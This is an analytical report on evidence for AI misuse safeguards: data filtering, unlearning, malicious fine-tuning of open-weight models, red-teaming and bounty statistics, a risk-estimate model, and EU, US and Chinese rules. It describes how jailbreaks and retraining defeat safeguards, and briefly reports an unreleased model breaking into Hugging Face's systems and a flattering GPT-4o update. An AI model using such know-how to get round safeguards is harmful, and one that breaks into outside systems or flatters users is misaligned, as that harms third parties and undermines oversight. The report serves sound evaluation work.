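Data filtering should produce a model that knows less about the dangerous subject than one trained on the full text, but as much about everything else. A filter fails if the documents it misses still contain the dangerous knowledge, or if it removes so much ordinary biology that the model becomes a poor assistant for biologists. Developers have to train models to find this out, because they can't put a single document back into a finished model and rerun the comparison. They can try the filter on small models first, but a larger model may work out facts that a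 small one couldn't.

Filtering may be harder to undo than refusal training. Someone who can retrain a model may be able to weaken its refusals fairly easily, since the model still has the underlying knowledge. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering can therefore build tamper-resistant safeguards into models that anyone can download. As the Frontier Model Forum warned, though, users can still supply the missing knowledge themselves, and a model with a web browser can look it up.

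Companies publish much less about filtering than about refusals. Anthropic writes that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" for Fable 5.1, but does not describe which subjects the classifiers removed or what difference this made. It judged that the finished model still reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so the release depended on the safeguards around the model.

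### Releasing a model that anyone can modify

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can't ban an account, withdraw a bad version or make users run a classifier, and users can retrain the model to stop it from refusing. Most of the evidence described so far is therefore of little use for deciding whether to release such a model.

Before releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one dangerous. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on hacking competitions where the goal is to break into a system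 and retrieve hidden text.

In capability tests, the modified model did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below its High threshold in both fields. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the modified model didn't reach High, even after training with OpenAI's own advanced tools.

OpenAI also considered how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model scored about as well as, or better than, gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities of open-weight models but wouldn't substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

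OpenAI's argument differs from the one behind Fable 5. OpenAI assumed the safeguards were already gone and argued that the model without them was weak enough to release, so it didn't have to show that any safeguard would survive an attack. Giving the model a browser also made the biology test more realistic, because the model could look up whatever its training data lacked.

The argument is only as good as OpenAI's attempt to make the model dangerous. OpenAI had to reach its conclusion in August 2025, while attackers can keep the weights for years and use better training methods and tools. If a later attacker does much better, the company can't take the model back. The argument also works only for models that stay below High after they are modified. If the modified version reaches High, a developer that wants to release the model openly needs a safeguard that survives retraining. *Open Technical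 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several papers on how fine-tuning can undermine a model's safety training. This weakness is why researchers are interested in changing what the model knows.

### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning is meant to give a finished model the benefits of data filtering. The developer trains the model further to make it do badly on text about the dangerous subject while keeping its answers on other subjects the same. This takes far less computation than training a new model from scratch, and developers can use it when they discover a dangerous ability late.

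The usual test combines multiple-choice questions about the dangerous subject with a general knowledge test. If each question has four answers, a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%, the same as guessing. Its score on the general knowledge test should barely change.

A low score after unlearning doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone, because the model may only have learned not to express it. Researchers can check this by briefly retraining the model and testing it again. If it scored 70% before unlearning, 30% afterward and 60% after a short retraining, it has recovered 30 of the 40 points it lost, or 75%.

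Some of that recovery could come from the model learning the facts anew from the retraining material. To rule this out, researchers can retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on others that don't follow from them. If it starts answering questions about those other facts, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Researchers can also give the same retraining to a model that never saw the dangerous text. If the unlearning worked, the two models should be about equally slow to learn.

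In 2024, researchers repeatedly found that models could pass the multiple-choice test after unlearning but regain much of the knowledge with a little retraining. A developer that wants to count unlearning as a safeguard for an open-weight model would therefore need to report how much retraining it tried and how much of the knowledge returned.

Anthropic's description of how it trained Fable 5.1 mentions data filtering and later training in the values it wants Claude to have, but not unlearning. The description is short, so Anthropic may still use unlearning, but it would have good reasons not to. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share weights, so removing dangerous biology from them would also take that knowledge away from the vetted scientists who use Mythos 5.1. A classifier lets Anthropic decide customer by customer who can get that knowledge. Anthropic can also narrow a classifier within weeks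 if it blocks too much, as it did for Fable 5 in August, but it can't easily restore knowledge that a model has unlearned.

Unlearning is also less useful when a company keeps the weights on its own servers. Most users can't retrain such a model, so well-tested refusals and filters may be enough unless someone steals the weights. Unlearning would be much more useful in an open-weight model, but attackers can retrain one as often as they like.

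## When does red-teaming show that a safeguard is strong enough?

Even users who can't retrain a model can try to get past its filters and refusals. A company can't decide whether to release the model based only on the hours, attempts and successes counted in red-teaming. A safeguard that takes an expert 30 hours to break might stop most casual troublemakers but hardly slow down a criminal group.

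### The AI Security Institute's five principles

In February 2025 the AI Security Institute recommended a process in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the planned safeguards. Some block harmful answers, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence from red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of it or review what the developer gathered.
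4. Plan to repeat the tests, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. The Institute suggests showing this justification to outsiders and publishing a redacted version where possible.

Unless a developer states its requirement before testing, it can call any result sufficient. But the principles don't include a pass mark. The AI Security Institute later wrote that developers still needed to know what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk.

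### From red-team hours to a release decision

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to set such a threshold. Three of the researchers worked at the Institute. Their example is a developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to show that the model with safeguards adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm, *T*.

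Experts write a set of requests that a novice would need the model to answer. Red-teamers then try to get the answers from the protected model, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The scores produce a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests were fulfilled against the time spent.

Constant account bans would disrupt the test, so the developer leaves accounts active and tells testers when they would have been banned. It then adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures. From all the curves, the developer estimates *E*(*r*), the time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

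If a novice can make use of *Q* answers a day, *r* answers take *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected model. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer:

time needed = *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)

The developer combines this with experts' estimates of how often novices try and how long they persist:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers keep going. The developer calculates *R* with the protected model and again with no model. The difference is the risk the release adds, which must stay below *T*.

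Suppose ten novices a year make a serious attempt. Each needs 60 answers and can use three a day, so an attempt with an unprotected model would take 20 days. Four of the ten persist that long, and each of them has a 10% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.4 a year. If the safeguards add 30 days, an attacker has to persist for 50 days. If only one of the ten does, expected successes fall to 0.1 a year. If 0.02 successes a year would have happened without the model, the release adds 0.08. A developer with a limit of 0.1 extra successes a year could release the model.

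The result is also sensitive to these invented numbers. If real attackers were better than the testers and needed only 10 extra days, and three in ten lasted the full 30 days, the release would add 0.28 successes a year and the developer would have to hold it back. Red-teaming can improve the estimate of the extra days, but not of attackers' patience. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They still think it is generally better than no model, but they advise caution when a result depends heavily on its details.

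A universal jailbreak changes the estimate because an attacker may need weeks to get the first answer but hardly any extra time to get later ones. If the attacker publishes the method, everyone else can avoid the initial work too. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release, pay outsiders for jailbreaks, and even buy them on black markets. If the estimated risk is heading toward *T*, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In their example simulation, risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless, so a response within one month would have been soon enough.

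The month is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and it suits only slow kinds of harm. If an attacker could do serious damage within days or with a few answers, a developer probably couldn't react in time. The method also works poorly when there are many routes to harm, because no set of requests represents them all. Both problems are likely to arise with cyberattacks, which were the subject of the main robustness tests for Claude Fable 5.

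### Fable 5's tests before release

Anthropic called these tests essential to establishing that Fable 5 was safe enough for general use. It expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though not to be perfect. If a universal jailbreak became public, Anthropic would move quickly to update the safeguards.

Most testers worked from the same set of tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or creating ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so a failure would point to the safeguards rather than to the model's lack of skill. Many testers attacked Claude Opus 4.8, fitted with very similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself.

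| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one simpler task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, sometimes several steps of a malicious task |
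| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five more seeking a universal one | One browser attack and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Not stated | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 | Not stated | No task completed; inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

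The automated attacker gives the clearest comparison between models. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8 under their usual safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic argued that the remaining 5% didn't indicate a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

The Institute's findings are harder to interpret. Its testers had not reliably completed long malicious tasks when Anthropic published the results, but they were modifying their attack in ways that might make this possible. They also warned against ranking Fable 5's safeguards against others by the time and effort they had spent, because they had worked in a compressed period and had to adapt their methods to long agent tasks. Some of the two days presumably went into that adaptation, so a second attempt might be faster.

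Whether the safeguards met Anthropic's expectation depends on what Anthropic meant by withstanding an attack. They failed within hours if one harmful answer counts as a failure, but had held so far if only a universal jailbreak that completes whole tasks counts. Anthropic's next sentence is about universal jailbreaks, which suggests it meant the second, looser standard, but it didn't say so explicitly. It also described an expectation, not a condition for release, so a worse result wouldn't automatically have stopped the launch.

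It can be reasonable to release a model while tests continue, and Clymer and colleagues also recommend continuous testing. But the developer they describe already has an estimate below a stated limit on the day of release. Anthropic published no such limit for Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It promised to make repairs quickly but published no deadline for them.

Some results also appear to contradict each other because testers define success differently. *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11*, from the outside bounty program 0DIN, reports that 11 jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalog worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The unnamed partner had tried 30 public jailbreaks and found none that worked. 0DIN applied its own criteria and had to stop early when Fable 5 became unavailable, so 11 is probably an undercount by those criteria. A jailbreak on its list may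 still be much less serious than one that completes a cyberattack, and Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

### What 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak means

The rule of thumb for rare harms in A/B tests also applies to red-teaming. If testers spend 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 333 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, testers would have had a 5% chance of finding none.

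If 100 people each spent 10 hours on the model after launch, they would put in another 1,000 hours. At one discovery every 333 hours, they would have a 95% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. One person working for 40 hours would have about an 11% chance. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the bounty can't show that.

This calculation assumes that later attackers resemble the testers, which is doubtful. Bounty participants couldn't use Anthropic's API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic acknowledged both limits. Its own automated attacker could return to an earlier point, as many real attackers can.

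In Cunningham and colleagues' bounty program, no participant found a jailbreak that made the model behind the two-stage filter answer all the target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. More skilled experts outside the program, using better, automated tools, did find universal jailbreaks with substantial effort. The bounty had measured only how hard the filter was for its participants to break.

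The number of hours each person spends also matters. The one serious attack on Cunningham and colleagues' final system took 30 hours to discover. If an attack needs 30 hours of sustained work, 1,000 people trying for an hour each may never find it, while 20 people working for 50 hours each might. Anthropic reported the total hours for Fable 5's public bounty but not how many people took part or how long each person worked.

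The number of attempts is even less informative. Participants made 100,000 attempts in about 1,000 hours, or one every 36 seconds on average. At that rate, many attempts were probably small variations on a failed idea, and counting them separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The private bounty was the only one that tested Fable 5 itself, but its 2,000 submissions are too few to add much evidence. If Fable 5 were as weak as the modified Opus 4.8, where two in 100,000 attempts succeeded, the private bounty would have had a 96% chance of finding nothing. Even if attempts succeeded ten times as often, that chance would be about 67%. These figures assume that a submission is equivalent to an attempt, which may not be right.

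### Comparing two filters

Small counts also weaken a company's claim that a new filter is stronger than an old one. Anthropic's final system looks almost four times as strong as its older filter when the two are compared by the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities.

The 95% intervals, calculated from the Poisson distribution for rare events, are wide:

| Filter | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
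|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals mostly overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. The final system received about 22% of the combined attempts. If the filters were equally strong, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had about a 22% chance of turning up there, and one or none would do so about 15% of the time. The new filter is probably stronger, but luck could plausibly explain the difference.

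More testing could settle whether the filters differ in strength. If red-teamers had also attacked the final system 695,000 times and found three vulnerabilities, equally strong filters would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. At the pace of the actual test, which took 1,736 hours, that many attacks would take about 6,100 hours.

Even then, the comparison wouldn't be entirely fair, because the filters guarded different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the target questions and bounty payments during the project. They also point out that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time, 30 hours. But the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single discovery time, even if a typical attack takes equally long to find on both filters.

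### Who tests, and with what access

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could make its red team at least as dangerous as the novice attackers it stands in for. The developer hires contractors for their skill, pays them a wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards, and drops those who do much worse than their peers. Bounty participants earn money only when they succeed. Nobody on the team owns shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer a smooth launch. Testers also get at least as much information and access as real attackers would have.

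Red-teamers who are paid only for successful jailbreaks can get bored and give up when nobody succeeds, so a low number of jailbreaks may partly reflect people giving up. Fable 5's private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic continued it as hourly paid work to keep people engaged.

OpenAI had four unnamed private organizations red-team the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. The testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, so they could look for weak points much more systematically than an ordinary user. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to unlock forbidden behavior without making the model much less capable. This is encouraging given how much the testers could see. But OpenAI didn't publish how many hours they spent testing, so readers can't calculate how high the true rate of successful jailbreaks might still be.

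The organizations had also worked with OpenAI on earlier launches. Experience helps testers find subtle faults, but a firm that hopes for another contract has some reason to stay on good terms with its client. Paying the testers for each successful attack would reduce that concern, but OpenAI didn't describe how it pays them.

OpenAI's own automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours in one measured part of the work. It had access to Astra's written reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't see. It found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The computing total shows a serious effort, but it can't be converted into the time a human attacker would need.

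Fixed sets of attacks can exaggerate progress. Astra's trained refusals resisted 98.2% of one set of severe biological attacks, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had generated the attacks by instructing other models to break earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do badly. Half the attacks came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce Astra's training data, which makes the result more convincing. A fairer comparison would also include attacks designed to defeat Astra.

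Google publishes less of this kind of evidence for its newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists changes in content safety scores from automated evaluations, not from human evaluation or red-teaming. These scores can't show how long a skilled person would need to break the safeguards. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks, including weapons and cyberattacks. In July 2026 it was the only such report listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page. Google DeepMind's framework involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", which leaves much of the choice to Google.

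Government testers don't depend on a company for their income, and they can test the same safeguards repeatedly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving CAISI (the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and UK AISI direct access to its classifiers' scores, and daily contact during critical phases. Anthropic found that sustained work let outside teams discover more complex vulnerabilities than a single evaluation would. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, also as continuing work not tied to one launch. OpenAI, however, names no government tester in its account of Astra's safeguards.

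The meaning of a red-teaming result depends on how much access the testers had. If testers who can see the classifier's scores need two days to break a safeguard, an outsider would probably need longer, so the result is a cautious estimate of the safeguard's strength. If testers with less access than real attackers find nothing, the result is too optimistic. Readers therefore need to know what access the testers had as well as how many hours they spent, but Anthropic didn't specify what the Institute's testers could see when they attacked Fable 5.

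A drawback of continuing tests is that the company can launch before they finish, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Red-teaming can delay a launch only if the company waits for the results and is willing to act on them. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release but didn't publish what result would have made it wait longer.

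## What evidence do laws and regulators require?

Most laws on advanced AI require companies to test their models, explain their release decisions and report serious incidents, but leave the companies to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Fewer rules require safeguards to meet a standard set by someone other than the company. China has numerical limits, while Europe and Britain have qualitative standards for the narrower problems of AI-generated sexual images and children's access to pornography.

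| Rules | Evidence about the model | Evidence about safeguards | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Test results for severe risks, judged by criteria the company sets | Tests of whether they withstand attack | The European Commission's AI Office | By release, though most test details can follow up to 15 business days later |
| California: SB 53 | Summary of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk | Account of how the company chooses and reviews them | The public | By release |
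| China: GB/T 45654-2025 | At least 90% of sampled answers free of listed risks | At least 95% of forbidden questions refused, and at most 5% of permitted ones | The officials who register the service | At registration |
| UK: Online Safety Act, for age checks | None | The check is accurate, robust, reliable and fair | The regulator, Ofcom, if it asks | While the service operates |

### Europe's rules for the most advanced models

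The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers of these models to run state-of-the-art tests, including adversarial ones, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Article 55 doesn't specify what test results are acceptable or how effective safeguards must be.

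A code of practice gives more detail on some of the requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another adequate way that it complies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list.

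The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows a company to release a model only if the company has judged its systemic risks acceptable. The company has to define measurable tiers of risk in advance, describe the safeguards each tier needs, and explain how it will decide what is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model or attackers get around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the company has to withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

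Anthropic has therefore promised European regulators that it will hold back a model if the risk is unacceptable, a commitment that is no longer in its own policy. The practical difference may be small, because each company defines "acceptable" for itself.

The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or retraining, given how the company plans to release the model. The more a release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company has to test it. Anthropic relied on filters to make Fable 5 safe for the public, so it would need extensive evidence from attacks on those filters. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss-120b was too weak to be very dangerous even without safeguards, so most of its evidence could concern the model's abilities. This is a sensible way to decide how much to test, but it doesn't set a standard for the results.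 A regulator who read Fable 5's red-teaming results would still have to decide whether filters that let through single harmful answers within hours were "sufficiently robust".

Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. The testers can't depend on the company financially, which could rule out a red-teaming firm that gets most of its income from one lab. They also need enough time, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The AI Security Institute had only a few days with Fable 5 before its release. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke the Code, because the Institute was one of several testers and the Code gives 20 days as an example.

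### The report that justifies a release

A company that follows the Code gives the AI Office a Model Report for each new model. The report must argue in detail that the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that argument would fail, and explain how the company made its decision. The report is much closer to a safety case than a typical system card is.

The report must contain all the test results needed to understand the risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test. It must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. It must describe the safeguards, explain why they are robust enough, and state their limitations. The Code doesn't list red-teaming hours or miss rates, but these probably belong among the test results, since the required tests must also cover safeguards.

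The AI Office gets the report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

A company has to submit the report by the time it releases the model, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim version at release and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must include the argument for release but can leave out the detailed test results. People could therefore be using a model for up to about three weeks before the regulator receives most of the evidence for the company's conclusions.

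If a company deliberately changes a model after release in a way that seriously undermines its original argument, the Code requires the company to complete a new assessment before users get the change. This could apply to weakening a safeguard as well as to making the model more capable. For example, if Anthropic's argument for Fable 5 had relied on blocking almost all biology questions, Anthropic might have needed a new assessment before narrowing the biology filter in August 2026. Anthropic could reply that the narrower filter still stopped the dangerous requests, so the argument still held. Outsiders would need to see the Model Report to judge.

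The Code exempts a model from outside testing if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The new model can't score meaningfully higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must have no reason to expect significantly more risk. OpenAI used a much looser version of this reasoning when it said it published no safety report on GPT-4.1 because the model wasn't "frontier".

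### What the Commission can do after release

The European Commission's main enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that enforcement for models already on the market starts in 2027.

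According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the Commission can demand a company's documents. If they are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern", it can ask the company to add safeguards. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

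These powers let the European Commission judge a company on more than what it chooses to publish. But the Commission needs people who are as good at attacking a filter as the companies' own testers. When the safety chapter came out in July 2025, the experts who had led its drafting supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also urged the office to make its hiring more like that of the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff far more than government normally does.

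The Commission's powers over unreleased models are less clear. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Yet Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development, and companies that sign the Code agree to manage risk throughout a model's life. This uncertainty matters because a model can do harm before release, as an unreleased OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face's systems.

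### When weak safeguards make a product illegal

One European rule goes further and bans a product if its safeguards are inadequate. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not offer AI systems in the EU that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly generate such material without significant technical changes. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

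Under the amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of producing the material. Examples include data cleaning, refusal training and filters. Companies must take foreseeable misuse into account, including simple ways around the safeguards, and correct misuse they observe or others report.

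The word "demonstrably" suggests that a company needs test results as well as a filter. It is uncertain how good those results must be. The article refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the explanatory text also accepts those that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. *The Digital Omnibus on AI*, an analysis by another law firm, Bristows, concludes that companies don't have to make harmful output impossible. That seems right, because no filter could meet such a standard. But neither the article nor the explanatory text sets a maximum miss rate, so regulators and courts will have to decide which failures are acceptable.

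The standard will also rise over time. A filter that was adequate at launch may no longer match the state of the art if competitors develop a much better one. Open-weight models raise a different problem, because users can retrain them. The law refers to what people can do without "significant technical modification", but doesn't define how much retraining is significant. If an hour of cheap retraining removes a model's safeguards, the developer could face a dispute over whether that was a significant modification.

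### The "safety component" rule

The AI Act's strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, and an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safeguard. The amended definition of a safety component covers parts of a product or AI system that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger people or property.

An AI system that stops elevator doors from closing when it detects a person between them on camera is a safety component. It is high-risk if EU product safety law covers the elevator and requires an outside body to assess the elevator before sale. An AI system that only decides where empty elevators should wait is not a safety component unless its failure could endanger someone.

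If the door detector is high-risk, its maker must manage its risks, document how it works, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The maker must also test it before sale against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. For example, a suitable threshold might be missing no more than one person in 100,000. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers of misuse safeguards also set requirements before testing, but for high-risk systems the law requires it.

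A chatbot's biology filter could also fit the definition of a safety component, since it is meant to protect people's health. But that alone doesn't make it high-risk, because a general chatbot isn't normally a product that needs an outside safety assessment under those laws. Europe therefore has more specific testing rules for a device that keeps elevator doors from closing on a passenger than for a filter meant to prevent a biological attack. This is partly because engineers have decades of experience measuring how elevator safety devices fail, while developers of misuse filters are still working out what to measure.

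The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component. The old wording risked covering AI systems that posed little danger, so the new text excludes those used only for convenience, efficiency and similar purposes. It still covers systems whose failure would endanger health or safety.

The amendments also delayed the high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. According to the European Parliament, the requirements will now apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for safety components in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The new rules on which systems count as safety components also start to apply on August 2, 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Until then, ordinary product safety law still covers the elevator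 and its door detector.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, reviews before release whether those safeguards are adequate, and uses outside testers.

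By the time such a company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If Google released a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro today and published its first safety results three weeks later, it would probably break the law, even if it called the model a "preview".

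SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. A company that promised a miss rate below 5% would break the law if it knowingly released a filter that missed 8%, but if it had promised only to "sufficiently minimize" risk, it could release the same filter and argue that it had kept its word. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written separate documents for legal compliance, so a promise that appears only in their better-known safety policies may not be enforceable under SB 53.

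New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes publication duties similar to those in California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went much further and would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could then have challenged a release even if the company had published everything required and followed its own framework. The governor agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the bill closer to California's law.

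Supporters of the prohibition could argue that disclosure doesn't stop a company from openly releasing a dangerous model. The main argument against the prohibition is that nobody had defined an unreasonable risk in a way that developers could test before launch. A company might have learned only in court that 1,000 hours of red-teaming weren't enough. Disclosure requirements avoid this problem, and the evidence they produce could help lawmakers write a more precise standard later.

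Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules, for instance by confirming that the right people received the safeguard test results before they approved a release. An auditor can also test whether the safeguards work, which takes skilled attackers, access to the model and much more time. A check of the first kind might have found nothing wrong with OpenAI's launch of the flattering GPT-4o update, because the company had followed its usual process. An annual audit may come months after a release, when the company could already have replaced both the model and its filters.

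### China's pass marks

China's standard for generative AI services is unusual because it limits both dangerous answers and unnecessary refusals. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on November 1, 2025, and is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people.

The standard describes three tests of a model's output:

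- For general content, the tester asks at least 1,000 questions and has people check the answers, then checks another sample of at least 1,000 with automated tools. At least 90% of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks.
- For necessary refusals, the tester draws at least 300 questions from a bank of 500 or more that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95%.
- For unnecessary refusals, the tester draws at least 300 questions from another bank of 500 or more that the model should answer. It may refuse at most 5%.

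Suppose a company uses 300 questions for each refusal test. Its model has to refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and at most 15 of the permitted ones. If it refuses 288 forbidden questions (96%) and 18 permitted ones (6%), it passes the first test and fails the second. The company could make the model less cautious and try again. If the model then refuses 286 forbidden questions (95.3%) and 13 permitted ones (4.3%), it passes both.

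The company can't pass by refusing everything or by answering everything. The European Code encourages developers to reduce biological risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but doesn't limit how many harmless requests a model may refuse. SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it can be to meet both of China's limits at once. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, just within China's limit, but only 82.9% of the requests it should have refused. SecureBio's biology questions are very different from the Chinese ones, so this comparison doesn't show whether Astra would pass in China.

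With a sample of 300 questions, passing also depends a lot on chance. If the questions come from a large bank, a model that would refuse exactly 95% of the forbidden questions has about a 57% chance of passing the first refusal test. One that would refuse only 93% has about a 10% chance. A larger sample would distinguish the two models more reliably.

The choice of questions may matter even more. A company that assesses itself builds its own question banks, within rules on size and coverage, so it can influence how hard the test is. The refusal test doesn't require skilled attackers to try to get forbidden answers, so passing it is weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks.

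China's list of risks is much broader than those in the American and European rules for advanced models. It includes discrimination, violations of privacy and incitement to "overthrow the socialist system", so the same test measures both safety and compliance with political censorship. The bank of questions that a model should answer has to include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't avoid political risk by having its model refuse to discuss politics.

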